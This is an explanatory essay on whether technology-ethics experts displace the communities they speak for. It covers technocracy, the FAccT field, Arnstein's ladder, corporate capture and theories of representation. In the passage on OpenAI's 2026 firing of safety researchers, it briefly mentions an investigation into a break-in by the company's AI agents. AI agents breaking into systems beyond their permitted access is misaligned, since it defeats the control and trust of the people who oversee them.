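# Do technology-ethics experts displace the communities they speak for?

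## What are technocracy, tech ethics and displacement?

Governments and companies use algorithms to score and sort people when deciding who gets a loan, whose benefit claim an inspector opens, and who waits in jail for trial. Checking these algorithms for bias and other harms has become an occupation, and its members often speak for the people being scored. Critics say these experts risk becoming technocrats.

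Suppose a city builds software that gives every welfare claimant a risk score, to catch mistaken and fraudulent claims. Officials worry about discrimination and ask specialists whether the algorithm is fair. The specialists compare how often it wrongly flags men and women, or citizens and migrants, and recommend repairs. At a neighbourhood meeting, claimants ask why the city scores them at all. The specialists may do excellent work without addressing that question, because the city did not ask them to. Amsterdam has had a real dispute of this kind.

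### Technocracy

The word "technocracy" comes from the Greek for skill and for power. William H. Smyth, an English-born American engineer, is usually credited with giving it its modern meaning in 1919, and a North American political movement made it popular in the 1930s. In the strong sense, technocracy is a form of government in which experts rule and settle every major question by evidence and technical method. Pure cases hardly exist. In the weak sense, an elected government stays in place but hands particular decisions to experts because it considers those decisions technical. The standard example is a central bank, where unelected economists set interest rates. The dispute over tech ethics is almost entirely about the weak sense.

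Experts can also influence decisions without formal power to make them. An adviser who works out the options and describes the drawbacks of each shapes what an elected official can sensibly choose.

The usual defence of delegating decisions to experts is that politicians choose the goals and experts choose the means. A parliament sets the goal of stable prices, for example, and the central bank works out which interest rate will achieve it. Voters can still vote out the politicians who chose the goal. The arrangement suits areas where people broadly agree on the goal, can measure progress towards it and have reliable evidence about what works.

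It also requires some agreement on which questions concern means. In the benefits example, the city council might say that it chose the end (fewer wrongful payments, without discrimination) and left the means to specialists. A claimant who agrees with the council on every statistic could still reply that scoring poor people is more than a means, and that the council should have put it to a public vote.

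### Who counts as a tech-ethics expert

A tech-ethics expert is someone whose recognised work is to judge or improve the ethics of technology, such as a fairness researcher, an auditor, an ethics consultant or a member of a company's ethics board. Universities, employers and clients give this recognition, because the occupation has no licence like the one doctors hold. The occupation took shape in several ways in the second half of the 2010s.

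The academic route began with a 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract for the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, mentions "growing anxieties" about machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. The workshops led to a separate conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in February 2018. For that meeting, ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, more than 450 attendees, and funding from sources including foundations, Google and Facebook. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. The name now also refers to the research field around it. In 2026, authors submitted a record 985 papers and the organisers accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the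 FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes how the subject has widened from fairness in machine-learning models to include law, policy and philosophy.

The best available figures on who these researchers are come from a small survey. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. About three quarters of those who replied claimed expertise in science or engineering, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts (some claimed both). Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". With a response rate of 6.5%, these numbers are a rough guide at most. But 42% placed themselves in a marginalised or disadvantaged group, which matters for everything that follows because the same person can be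 both an expert and one of the people affected.

Companies call this work responsible AI, a set of practices such as bias tests, impact assessments and explainable models meant to make AI systems fair and accountable. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. They date most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to 2018. In the earlier studies, the work typically depended on individual advocates. Some developers found possible biases by chance, or raised fairness in casual conversations with colleagues. Studies from 2023 onwards report dedicated roles, including responsible-AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some employers now count good documentation towards performance targets.

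Job titles are a poor guide to who does this work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, most of them with current or former company ethics workers, whose titles included "Researcher", "Engineer" and "Program Manager". Some worked on responsible-AI teams and others in trust and safety or civic integrity departments. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) adds that the teams are new and small, and that contractors and volunteers sometimes fill essential roles the company has not paid for.

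Auditors and consultancies are the newest branch. Britain has counted them most carefully, under the name AI assurance, which means measuring and vouching for the trustworthiness of AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the sector at more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. Most of those companies also do other work, but the law firm Burges Salmon quotes an official count of 84 specialised assurance companies, up from 17 in a 2023 government study. Ministers want to turn the trade into a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills and moving later to certification or registration. They also concede that the quality of these firms' services is unclear. In 2026 the trade association techUK still found no agreed competency framework, no clear career path and no professional body to set standards.

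### Affected communities and the decisions that concern them

An affected community consists of the people whom a tool scores, watches or sorts, whether or not they use it or anyone asked them about it. The word "community" can overstate the ties between these people. Welfare claimants in one city may never have met, and people whom an algorithm groups together may not know that the group exists. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, illustrate this with American credit. When lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, people could see the pattern on a map and organise against it. Credit scores are individual and abstract, so people find them harder to contest together. Farrell and Fourcade add that people who want to answer back to such systems typically need specialists with computing expertise to convey their message. Experts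 can therefore be useful to affected communities, but they also become intermediaries.

Two kinds of decision affect these communities. The use decision is whether to use a tool at all. A design decision is about how the tool should work, assuming it will be used: which data go in, how high a score triggers an inspection, which groups the testers compare, what a claimant can appeal. In the opening example, the city asked its specialists about design, but the claimants asked whether the tool should be used at all.

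The use decision is within the field's remit. ACM FAccT's statement of scope includes the research question of "whether decisions should be outsourced to data- and code-driven computing systems". The two decisions are also connected. A city can decide to drop a tool because of a bad result on a bias test. A redesign can also change a tool's purpose so much that the city has to decide again whether to use it, as it would if it turned its fraud score into a search for people missing out on benefits.

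### Three kinds of displacement

Experts displace an affected community when they take its place in setting the agenda (displacement of agenda), being heard (displacement of voice) or making decisions (displacement of authority). The three often occur together, but each can occur alone, as some invented cases show.

A housing office plans to score applicants for public flats and hires consultants to run workshops where applicants speak freely and vote. The office has promised to obey the vote, but the consultants wrote the ballot, which asks only whether the score should guard more carefully against errors that hurt large families or errors that hurt single people. The applicants have a voice, and they have authority over that one choice, but they do not control the *agenda*. They cannot raise the shortage of flats or ask whether the office should score anyone.

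Suppose legislators hold a hearing on software that watches students through their webcams during exams. Two researchers testify about what students go through, opening with the students' own demand to ban the software. No student testifies. The agenda is still the students', and the legislators make the decision, as they would have anyway. But the students lose their voice at the hearing, because they can't answer questions, correct the researchers or disagree with one another in public.

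*Authority.* For years, parents at a school have voted on each new monitoring tool. The school district then gives that vote to an ethics board of specialists. Parents still set the agenda and speak at every meeting, but the board now decides.

The parents had a vote they could lose, but the claimants in the benefits example never had one. The council had the power to decide, so a panel of experts that took over the decision would displace the council. Saying that the panel displaced the claimants' authority implies that claimants ought to have had some, which is a moral claim that needs its own defence. The example also shows that experts need not be the ones who start a displacement, since the city wrote the narrow question and the specialists accepted it.

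In a last invented case, an expert changes a community's mind without displacing it. A tenants' association suspects that a landlord's screening software marks down people who have complained about repairs, so it hires a statistician. She reads the manual, tests the suspicion and reports that complaints make no difference but past evictions count heavily, even those that a court threw out. The tenants still run the campaign. They decide to fight the software over its use of evictions instead, and their own members speak at the council meeting while she answers technical questions.

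The programme of the field's 2019 conference includes something close to this. ACM FAccT's *Implications and Translation Tutorials* include a session on pretrial risk assessment, which scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The presenters had helped draft a statement of concerns reflecting the views of more than 120 advocacy organisations, and they wanted to start designing an independent, community-driven audit. Advocacy organisations are not the defendants, so even here there is some question about whose voice is heard.

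### Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation

Officials can invite people into a decision and still give them no power over it. The best-known scale for judging how much power participants have comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (July 1969), she defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and sorted what she had seen into eight rungs, listed here from the top down.

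| Rung | Arnstein's group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern the programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold the dominant say over a plan, through a majority of seats or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
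| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials explain, with no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to cure residents of their supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials seat residents on powerless committees to win their support |

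She argues largely through examples. On the manipulation rung, neighbourhood councils signed proposals for a service centre without learning that it would only refer people to the same agencies across town. Consultation could be nearly as empty, as when officials at a New Haven meeting asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. But consultation sometimes worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes, until the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions.

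Experts appear all along Arnstein's ladder, and their position depends a good deal on who employs them. In Providence, black representatives objected that a plan put four playgrounds in the white district and only two in the black one. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot, which most residents did not follow, and they gave in. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners. After the show of hands, New Haven's residents went further. Their neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff and consultants. Arnstein thought partnership worked best where residents could hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers.

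By her count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the change. None reached the top rung, because the city council kept final approval.

Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also listed the objections to community control: that it encourages separatism, breaks up public services, costs more, clashes with professional standards and lets opportunists in the community exploit their neighbours. She asked readers not to take these objections lightly.

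The ladder has a further limit for the study of displacement because it mainly measures authority and misses who sets the agenda. Arnstein herself reported that survey after survey had found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most, when most of them did not know what else they could ask for. She suspected that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was possible. AI researchers still use her work. Dudy and colleagues, for example, cite it when they warn that the language of participation can hide weak forms of consultation.

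## Why might ethics experts become technocrats?

Critics of tech ethics worry about the questions that experts ask on the public's behalf, much as Arnstein worried about the playground surveys. Few of these critics think that fairness researchers want to govern anyone. They argue that the work leads there anyway, by steps that each look reasonable. Different critics stress different steps, but the argument needs four premises:

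1. Whether to use a tool is a question about values and power.
2. Experts gain standing by turning such questions into ones they can measure.
3. The use decision drops out in the translation.
4. Institutions then accept the experts' approval in place of public consent.

If all four claims are true, experts end up settling political questions that nobody asked them to settle, perhaps without noticing. The claim about values is philosophical, but the other three are about how people and institutions behave, so evidence could disprove them.

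### Whether to use a tool is a question about values and power

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis software that found the most errors on darker-skinned women. Microsoft then improved its software's accuracy across skin tones and described this as inclusion. A year earlier, the technologist and organiser Nabil Hassein had asked who would benefit from machines that reliably identify Black people. According to Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), companies like Microsoft saw inclusion as a repair to a faulty product, while Hassein saw it as a threat to communities with a long history of being surveilled. Better measurement can't settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether lower rates count for or against the software.

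*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) makes the point more generally, using two ideas from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A technology is incidentally political when its design settles a dispute within a community. For instance, error-prone welfare software can deepen spending cuts because claimants find automated decisions hard to appeal. A technology is inherently political when it depends on a certain social order and helps to sustain it. Training large language models, for example, takes so much computing power that it suits a market with a few giant companies.

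Decisions about whether to use a tool still depend heavily on facts. If a fraud score identifies wrongful payments no better than chance, the council and the claimants both have reason to drop it, and they need someone who can run the test. The premise can also extend to decisions that hardly anyone wants a referendum on, such as a bus timetable, which affects who gets to work on time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons grants that democratic decisions are costly and that the term "AI system" covers thousands of algorithms, many of them unimportant. The premise seems strongest for tools whose purpose the affected people dispute, such as fraud scores and police face recognition.

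### Experts gain standing by measuring

Insurers sort customers into risk groups and charge them accordingly. When American civil rights and feminist activists attacked this as discrimination, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex, technical and apolitical subject, according to *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), which draws on research by Rodrigo Ochigame. The argument shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way at all to whether their predictions were accurate. So technical framing can bring authority, although in this case it benefited companies rather than ethics experts.

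The best source of evidence about ethics work itself is *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), which draws on interviews with 75 people between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked for companies, and the rest included open-source contributors, academics and a small group of activists. One engineer disliked his organisation's model card, a standard form that describes a model and its limits, because another person might answer its questions differently. His team was building tools to fill in the card automatically, and he was unsure whether the process needed a person at all.

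Another participant, a woman of colour, worked on virtual-reality software that showed every user white hands. She asked for other skin colours and cited papers on why diversity brings customers back. When that failed, she described what it was like to see white hands in place of her own. She was told, in effect, that nobody had asked for the feature, and the team made the hands grey.

Widder concludes that numbers and outside authorities, not lived experience, make an ethical complaint legitimate in these workplaces. The engineer's case fits that conclusion well. The virtual-reality case fits it only partly, because published research helped the woman no more than her own experience did. The deciding factor there seems to have been whether paying customers wanted the change.

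The study can show that such things happen but not how often. Widder sought out suitable people and asked them for further contacts, tailored the questions to each interview, and interpreted the transcripts for themes. Of the 75 participants, 57 were men, and most lived in North America or Europe. Most built AI in some way, so the interviews are better evidence of how technologists see ethics work than of how ethics specialists see their own.

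J. Khadijah Abdurahman made a sharper version of the complaint in a 2019 essay, "FAT* Be Wilin'", whose title roughly means that the conference was out of line. The essay answered *Racial categories in Machine Learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019), which objected to treating fairness as a formal property of a model, because "Black" is a political category that society assigns to people. But the paper's remedy was also computational. It proposed software that would detect patterns of segregation, so that fairness methods would not have to rely on racial labels. Abdurahman replied that who has the power to classify people and decide what follows matters more than whether the classification is inaccurate or biased. An introduction in Logic magazine's *Issue 15 / Beacons*, which Abdurahman edited, objects to measuring race by harm at all, because this casts Black people as "objects of suffering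 without agency".

Yet numbers also help people who have little power. Witnesses have cited *Gender Shades* before the US Congress. A manager can dismiss one woman's complaint as a quirk, as the virtual-reality developer feared, but will find it harder to dismiss a tested disparity. Widder accepts this, but he objects to ranking numbers above other kinds of knowledge and wants technical work to be open about its limits. A defender of the field could add that measured claims deserve some of their authority because other people can check them, including those who dislike the result.

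### The use decision drops out

Greene and colleagues looked at seven public statements about ethical AI, published between December 2015 and May 2018. They came from organisations including OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit whose core members were large technology companies) and the workshop series that preceded FAccT. Greene annotated the texts for recurring themes, and his co-authors reviewed the results. They found that none of the statements treated "not building" as a real alternative. The human rights groups behind the Toronto Declaration came closest, writing that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risks are too high. The Partnership on AI ruled out only technologies that would violate human rights or international conventions.

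The Partnership also listed its work with experts separately from its work with "other stakeholders", who ranged from individual users to large companies buying AI. Greene and colleagues described the difference this way, "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." But they studied seven manifestos from the field's early years, which can't show what practitioners do day to day.

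Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, reviewed a wider range of efforts in companies, universities and governments, and similarly concluded that the debates are about how to build better technology, and seldom about whether to build it or who should decide. Nobody in these debates opposes ethics, so Green thinks the contest is over what the word covers and who defines it. Engineers who define an ethical problem as a design problem keep the authority to solve it. Geography also matters, since none of the 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that one analysis had found by 2019 came from Africa or South America.

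Laufer and colleagues, whose small survey supplied the figures on researchers' backgrounds and politics, also made a rough count of what researchers study. They coded 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021, by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper.

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% |
| Transparency | 26% |
| Accountability | 26% |
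| Long-term impact | 17% |

Most of the fairness papers examined unequal outcomes between social groups, and few asked whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers focused on self-governance, such as audit tools and industry standards, and largely left out regulation. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data, while 75 used a ready-made dataset.

Some of the researchers who answered the survey made the same argument as the critics. One complained of "technical/technocratic approaches to fairness", and another of a tendency to improve technologies bit by bit without asking where they are appropriate. Others had the opposite complaint, that the field had become all criticism, and one had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain". Only 42 people answered the questions about criticisms and remedies, and they had chosen to take part, so the survey can't show which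 view is more common.

This evidence suggests that the decision whether to use a tool at all gets too little weight, but it doesn't quite show that the decision is ignored. Laufer and colleagues did not count how many papers ask whether a tool should exist. They also ran a topic model, software that groups papers by shared words, and found that law, social science and ethics had grown into one of the most common themes by 2021.

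Ethics experts may also have good reason to leave aside whether a technology should be used. An engineer who calculates what a bridge can carry does not have to ask whether the town needs one, as long as someone else does. But in Green's account, tech ethics gives the wider public no role in defining the concerns or shaping the response.

Ethics experts do sometimes oppose a use of technology. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board's main reason was that the technology was not yet reliable enough. That reason would no longer apply once the technology improved enough, and Hassein's objection would then become more pressing.

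### Expert approval in place of public consent

Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for politics that happens inside a specialised part of society, away from elections and parliaments. Standards bodies, data scientists, professional campaign groups and FAccT itself are examples. People in these groups often settle disagreements with set methods and standards of evidence, and they compete for a limited range of jobs. They typically need qualifications or narrow expertise to join, which excludes most of the people the tools affect.

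Bogiatzis-Gibbons, following earlier writers, calls the result the "new technocracy". Its experts accept democracy and say they are helping an elected government reach goals that everyone shares. Meanwhile, a judgement about which families are risky goes into a predictive model as a technical choice. Most schemes for controlling AI give the public no chance to ask whether AI belongs in child protection at all. The exceptions are the few narrow categories of use that the European Union's AI Act bans.

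A company can benefit from experts' approval even when the experts have no power to withhold it. Axon's chief executive said that the ethics board would ensure responsible development, but he also made clear that the board had no veto and called it naive to say that the police shouldn't have the new technologies. Greene and colleagues see this as typical. They argue that consulting many stakeholders, mostly experts, makes a project look legitimate without committing anyone to act on what the stakeholders say.

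This premise assumes that experts take over decisions the public used to make. Where the public never gave consent, expert review adds a check without replacing any public decision. Banks, for example, did not put credit scores to a vote before fairness researchers began studying them. A tool ordered by an elected council already has some democratic backing. The bans in the AI Act also show that legislators can still decide which uses to allow while experts write standards.

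Critics can answer that expert approval removes the pressure for a public decision, so the public is never asked for its consent. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers often heard people at ethics events describe self-regulation as a way to stave off government rules. This shows what people in the industry hoped for, but it is much weaker evidence that the strategy worked.

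Handing the decision to the public would not remove the experts either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons considers the objection that ordinary people lack the knowledge to control AI, and replies that a citizens' body can call expert witnesses. But the body needs experts who disagree with one another, or the witnesses will capture it.

### The precedent of bioethics

Something like this may have happened in medicine a generation earlier. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John H. Evans traced the American debate about human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the 1990s. Theologians and scientists began by arguing about ends, such as what a human life is for and whether anyone should try to redesign the species. By the end, the influential writers mostly took a few ends as given (respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, acting justly) and asked whether a technique served them.

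Evans attributes the change to the officials whom bioethical arguments had to persuade. Scientists feared that legislators would restrict their research, so they preferred to deal with government advisory commissions. The commissioners were unelected and needed a way to reach decisions without appearing to impose their own values. Bioethicists met this need with a short list of principles that everyone supposedly shared, and they displaced the theologians. On this account, bioethicists gained influence by offering officials a usable form of argument, not by seizing power. Questions that didn't fit that form faded from official debate. Fairness metrics may suit a government agency because they, too, let officials make decisions without appearing to impose their own values.

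Bioethicists have good replies. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made the four principles famous, have long told critics that the principles are a starting point, and that people must interpret them for each case, weigh them against one another, and will still disagree. Shared principles also let a Catholic and an atheist on the same hospital committee reach a decision about a patient without first agreeing on the meaning of life. Public bodies also continued to discuss ends. From 2001, the President's Council on Bioethics, under Leon Kass, spent years on human dignity and the purposes of medicine.

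Informed consent is perhaps the most important reply to the criticism that ethics experts become technocrats. Bioethicists may have narrowed the public debate, but through the principle of autonomy they also helped give individual patients and research subjects a right to refuse. Welfare claimants whom a city scores usually have no comparable right.

Green cites a 1970s meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering at a time when the public was demanding a say. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the biologists treated the remaining issues as a technical problem that only they could credibly discuss. Green sees a parallel in the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft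 red lines that AI should never cross, and he says industry representatives had them removed. He was a disappointed participant, and this is only his side of the story.

### Critics inside the field

Most of these critics belong to the field they criticise. Luke Stark worked at Microsoft Research when he co-wrote the attack on the Partnership on AI, of which Microsoft was a member. Widder and Bogiatzis-Gibbons both published at FAccT. Weinberg found 58 critiques of computational fairness from 2015 to 2021 and sorted them into nine themes, including the absence of democratic deliberation. Her funding came from a US government programme run with Amazon, and the call for proposals presupposed AI's benefits.

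Practitioners also criticise their own field. In *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists*, Nkonde (2019) describes briefing the office of a congresswoman who later sponsored a bill requiring large companies to audit their algorithms. Nkonde still thought such efforts were not always enough, and urged her colleagues to challenge unequal power directly. FAccT's 2025 programme included a session on how venture-backed defence companies gain influence over military spending. So much public self-criticism suggests that these experts are not a closed group of technocrats.

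Critics give two reasons. Greene and colleagues fear that companies turn experts' criticism into something the experts would not recognise, for example by answering a protest against surveillance with a more accurate camera. The second reason is that a professor who attacks technocracy still speaks as an expert. Her paper may defend welfare claimants' right to refuse a score without including anything claimants themselves have said.

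To judge whether the field is absorbing its critics, it is better to ask whether their criticism changed anything. If silencing critics is evidence of technocracy and publishing them is evidence of absorption, nothing the field does could count in its favour. The record at FAccT is mixed. The conference added more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, after members complained about their absence. But its executive committee had no member from a civil rights or activist organisation at that time, according to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022).

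Researchers also dispute who counts as an insider. In December 2019 Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, accused technology companies of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid enforceable limits on their products. Some researchers replied that this ignored the scholars and activists in the field who resist harmful technology. But Safiya Noble, Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, all prominent critics of technology, sided with Ochigame, and Green reports that many such critics see their work as separate from tech ethics. If everyone who questions whether to use a technology counts as an outsider, the claim that insiders never question it is true by definition.

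### Are ethics experts too weak to be technocrats?

Many ethics experts lack the power of technocrats and struggle even to get a form filled in. When Widder asked participants which work felt like a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, which included ethics questionnaires and model cards. After one machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for a single product, the team gave her that job from then on.

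Companies have also parted with experts who caused trouble. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several co-authors about the harms of large language models. In 2020 Google wanted the paper withdrawn, saying it overlooked recent technical work that eased the problems. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Green writes that soon after the dispute, journalists revealed that Google had been telling researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its products. Google dismissed Mitchell in early 2021, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said individual staff had moved into product teams.

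In a dispute in October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Safety researchers do work related to that of ethics experts, but they worry more about dangerous AI than about unfair scoring. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company's reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job.

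The public record does not show who is right, but on either account OpenAI decided what its experts could tell outsiders and whether they kept their jobs. It also decides how they are organised. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company denied disbanding the team but did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

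Ethics experts with little power over their employers can still have some power relative to the communities they speak for, and so could displace them. Imagine that a bank is planning a new loan score and sets aside an hour of one meeting for ethics. No applicants are in the room. The bank's fairness researcher speaks for the hour, chooses which problems to raise, and loses the vote. She has no power over the bank, but the managers heard about applicants only from her, and she chose what to tell them.

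Even so, this counts as displacement only if the bank might otherwise have listened to applicants, and most banks would have skipped the hour. The charge is stronger where outsiders already had a place. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 and complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" there. But Access Now is also made up of professionals, and it was complaining about civil society's influence on member companies. It did not say that ethics experts had taken its place.

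Inside companies, experts can displace a community's voice and perhaps its agenda, but they rarely have the authority that would make them technocrats. They come closer to being technocrats when governments adopt what they write. Widder's example is the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which states that people differ over what makes AI trustworthy but still lists the key characteristics of trustworthy systems.

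### Technocracy and corporate capture

If companies have so much power over ethics experts, critics who warn of technocracy may have named the wrong problem. The problem may instead be corporate capture, in which companies use funding, jobs or access to data to gain control over the people who are supposed to scrutinise them. Captured experts have too little power, rather than too much as in a technocracy, and their sponsors use their reputations.

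Young and colleagues' central example is an audit of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the software and published a favourable paper at FAccT in 2021. Pymetrics had paid for the work and set the criteria, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. The authors disclosed all this in the published version and said the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

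Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had gone the other way, though they do not show that the findings were wrong. Reviews of drug trials give them some support. These reviews find that company-funded trials more often favour the company, even when the methods are rigorous, because sponsors can influence which studies get published and how authors interpret them.

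Independent funding would have removed the capture, but the audit might well have asked the same narrow question. Even if a charity had paid for it and Pymetrics had employed none of the authors, they might have applied the same test, since it came from US government guidelines on hiring, which compare the rates at which an employer selects different groups. They could have passed the software without asking whether job applicants should have to play its games at all.

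The two problems also have different remedies. Young and colleagues propose a field-wide registry of research funding to deal with capture. The other problem, as they describe it, is that academics and companies act "paternalistically as problem-solvers" for the people whom software harms. To address it, they want activists and advocates to make up a much larger share of the FAccT conference, possibly a majority. FAccT could adopt the registry and still be a meeting of experts, or it could bring in many more activists while technology companies paid for the venue. In 2020, for example, Google rented a flower shop in Barcelona for a workshop that featured the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against police surveillance.

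## When may an expert speak for a community?

Bringing more activists into a conference doesn't settle whom they speak for. People monitored by police software have rarely elected the researcher or campaigner who describes their situation. Political theorists used to discuss representation mostly with parliaments in mind, and they have only fairly recently paid much attention to unelected speakers.

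### What representation can mean

Much of this work starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). To represent people, in her short definition, is to make them "present again" in a place where they are absent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, she separated several things that the word covers. Authorisation is the process that gives a representative her position. Accountability concerns what the represented can do to her afterwards, such as voting her out. A representative may also resemble the people she represents, or act for them by advancing their interests. (Pitkin added symbolic representation, where someone stands for a group as an emblem, as a monarch might.)

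A speaker can resemble a community in some ways and act for it without being chosen by it or answerable to it. For example, a fairness researcher who once lived on benefits might testify about the score a city uses to flag possible benefit fraud. She has lived as the claimants do, though her income is now different. If her testimony persuades the city to stop penalising people who move house often, she has acted for the claimants, even though they did not appoint her and cannot dismiss her.

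Hanna Pitkin argued that good results are not enough to make someone a representative. A representative must also respond to people's wishes when serving their interests, and must treat them as capable of judging for themselves. That still leaves room for independence. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgement and would betray them by giving it up for their opinion. Experts may find this attractive, but Burke's voters could remove him, and in 1780 he abandoned the contest for his seat because he was going to lose.

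The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven ways of holding unelected international bodies to account, drawn up by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, and several also fit tech-ethics experts well. Peers assess a researcher's work, funders can withhold money, clients can go elsewhere and bad publicity can hurt a reputation, but the people being scored control almost none of these.

### Who has to accept the speaker?

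In *The Representative Claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) describes representation as a claim that all sorts of people make and others may reject. He thinks it is a mistake to treat representation as a fact that elections produce. Each claim has five parts: its maker, the subject put forward as representative, the object (the group as the claim portrays it), the referent (the actual people) and the audience.

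Suppose a digital-rights charity sends its policy director to tell a city council that benefit claimants want a fairer fraud score. The charity is the maker of this claim to represent them, and the director is its subject, the person presented as speaking for them. The object is the group the director describes, people who accept scoring but want fewer errors. The referent is the several thousand residents themselves, some of whom want no score at all and some of whom have never heard of it. The director could be honest and well informed and still describe a group that doesn't quite match those residents.

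In the conference abstract for *Making Representations*, Saward writes that constituents must accept or reject claims to represent them, and that political theorists should not rule on those claims from outside. But in practice a different audience may matter. Wilker points out in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that the audience can be the group itself, a wider electorate or the decision-makers. If the council believes the director, she has influence over the score whatever the claimants think, and they can't reject her claim to speak for them if they don't know she has made it.

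### Power without an appointment

*Speaking for Others*, by the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024), gives the fullest account of how informal political representatives gain influence and what that influence demands of them. These are people or organisations that an audience treats as speaking or acting for a group, although no election or other systematic procedure chose them. Being treated this way is enough to make someone a representative. If a woman complains about her own street at a council meeting and the councillors take her to be speaking for the neighbourhood, she has become its representative without meaning to.

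Audiences treat one person as speaking for a group when they attribute her words to the whole group, consider her a credible source on what its members want, rely on her account of them, or invite her to stand in for them. Legislators who ask an AI ethicist what "marginalised communities" think of face recognition are doing at least two of these.

Salkin's main historical example is Booker T. Washington. Speaking to black and white southerners in Atlanta in 1895, Washington called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and pledged his race's "patient, sympathetic help" to white southerners. Black Americans had not elected him to make concessions for them. W. E. B. Du Bois, his most famous critic, attacked both the concessions and the way Washington had come to speak for all of them. But Du Bois thought a people needed leaders. In 1903 he argued for educating and training them,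 because otherwise half-trained demagogues would keep the leadership positions they already largely held.

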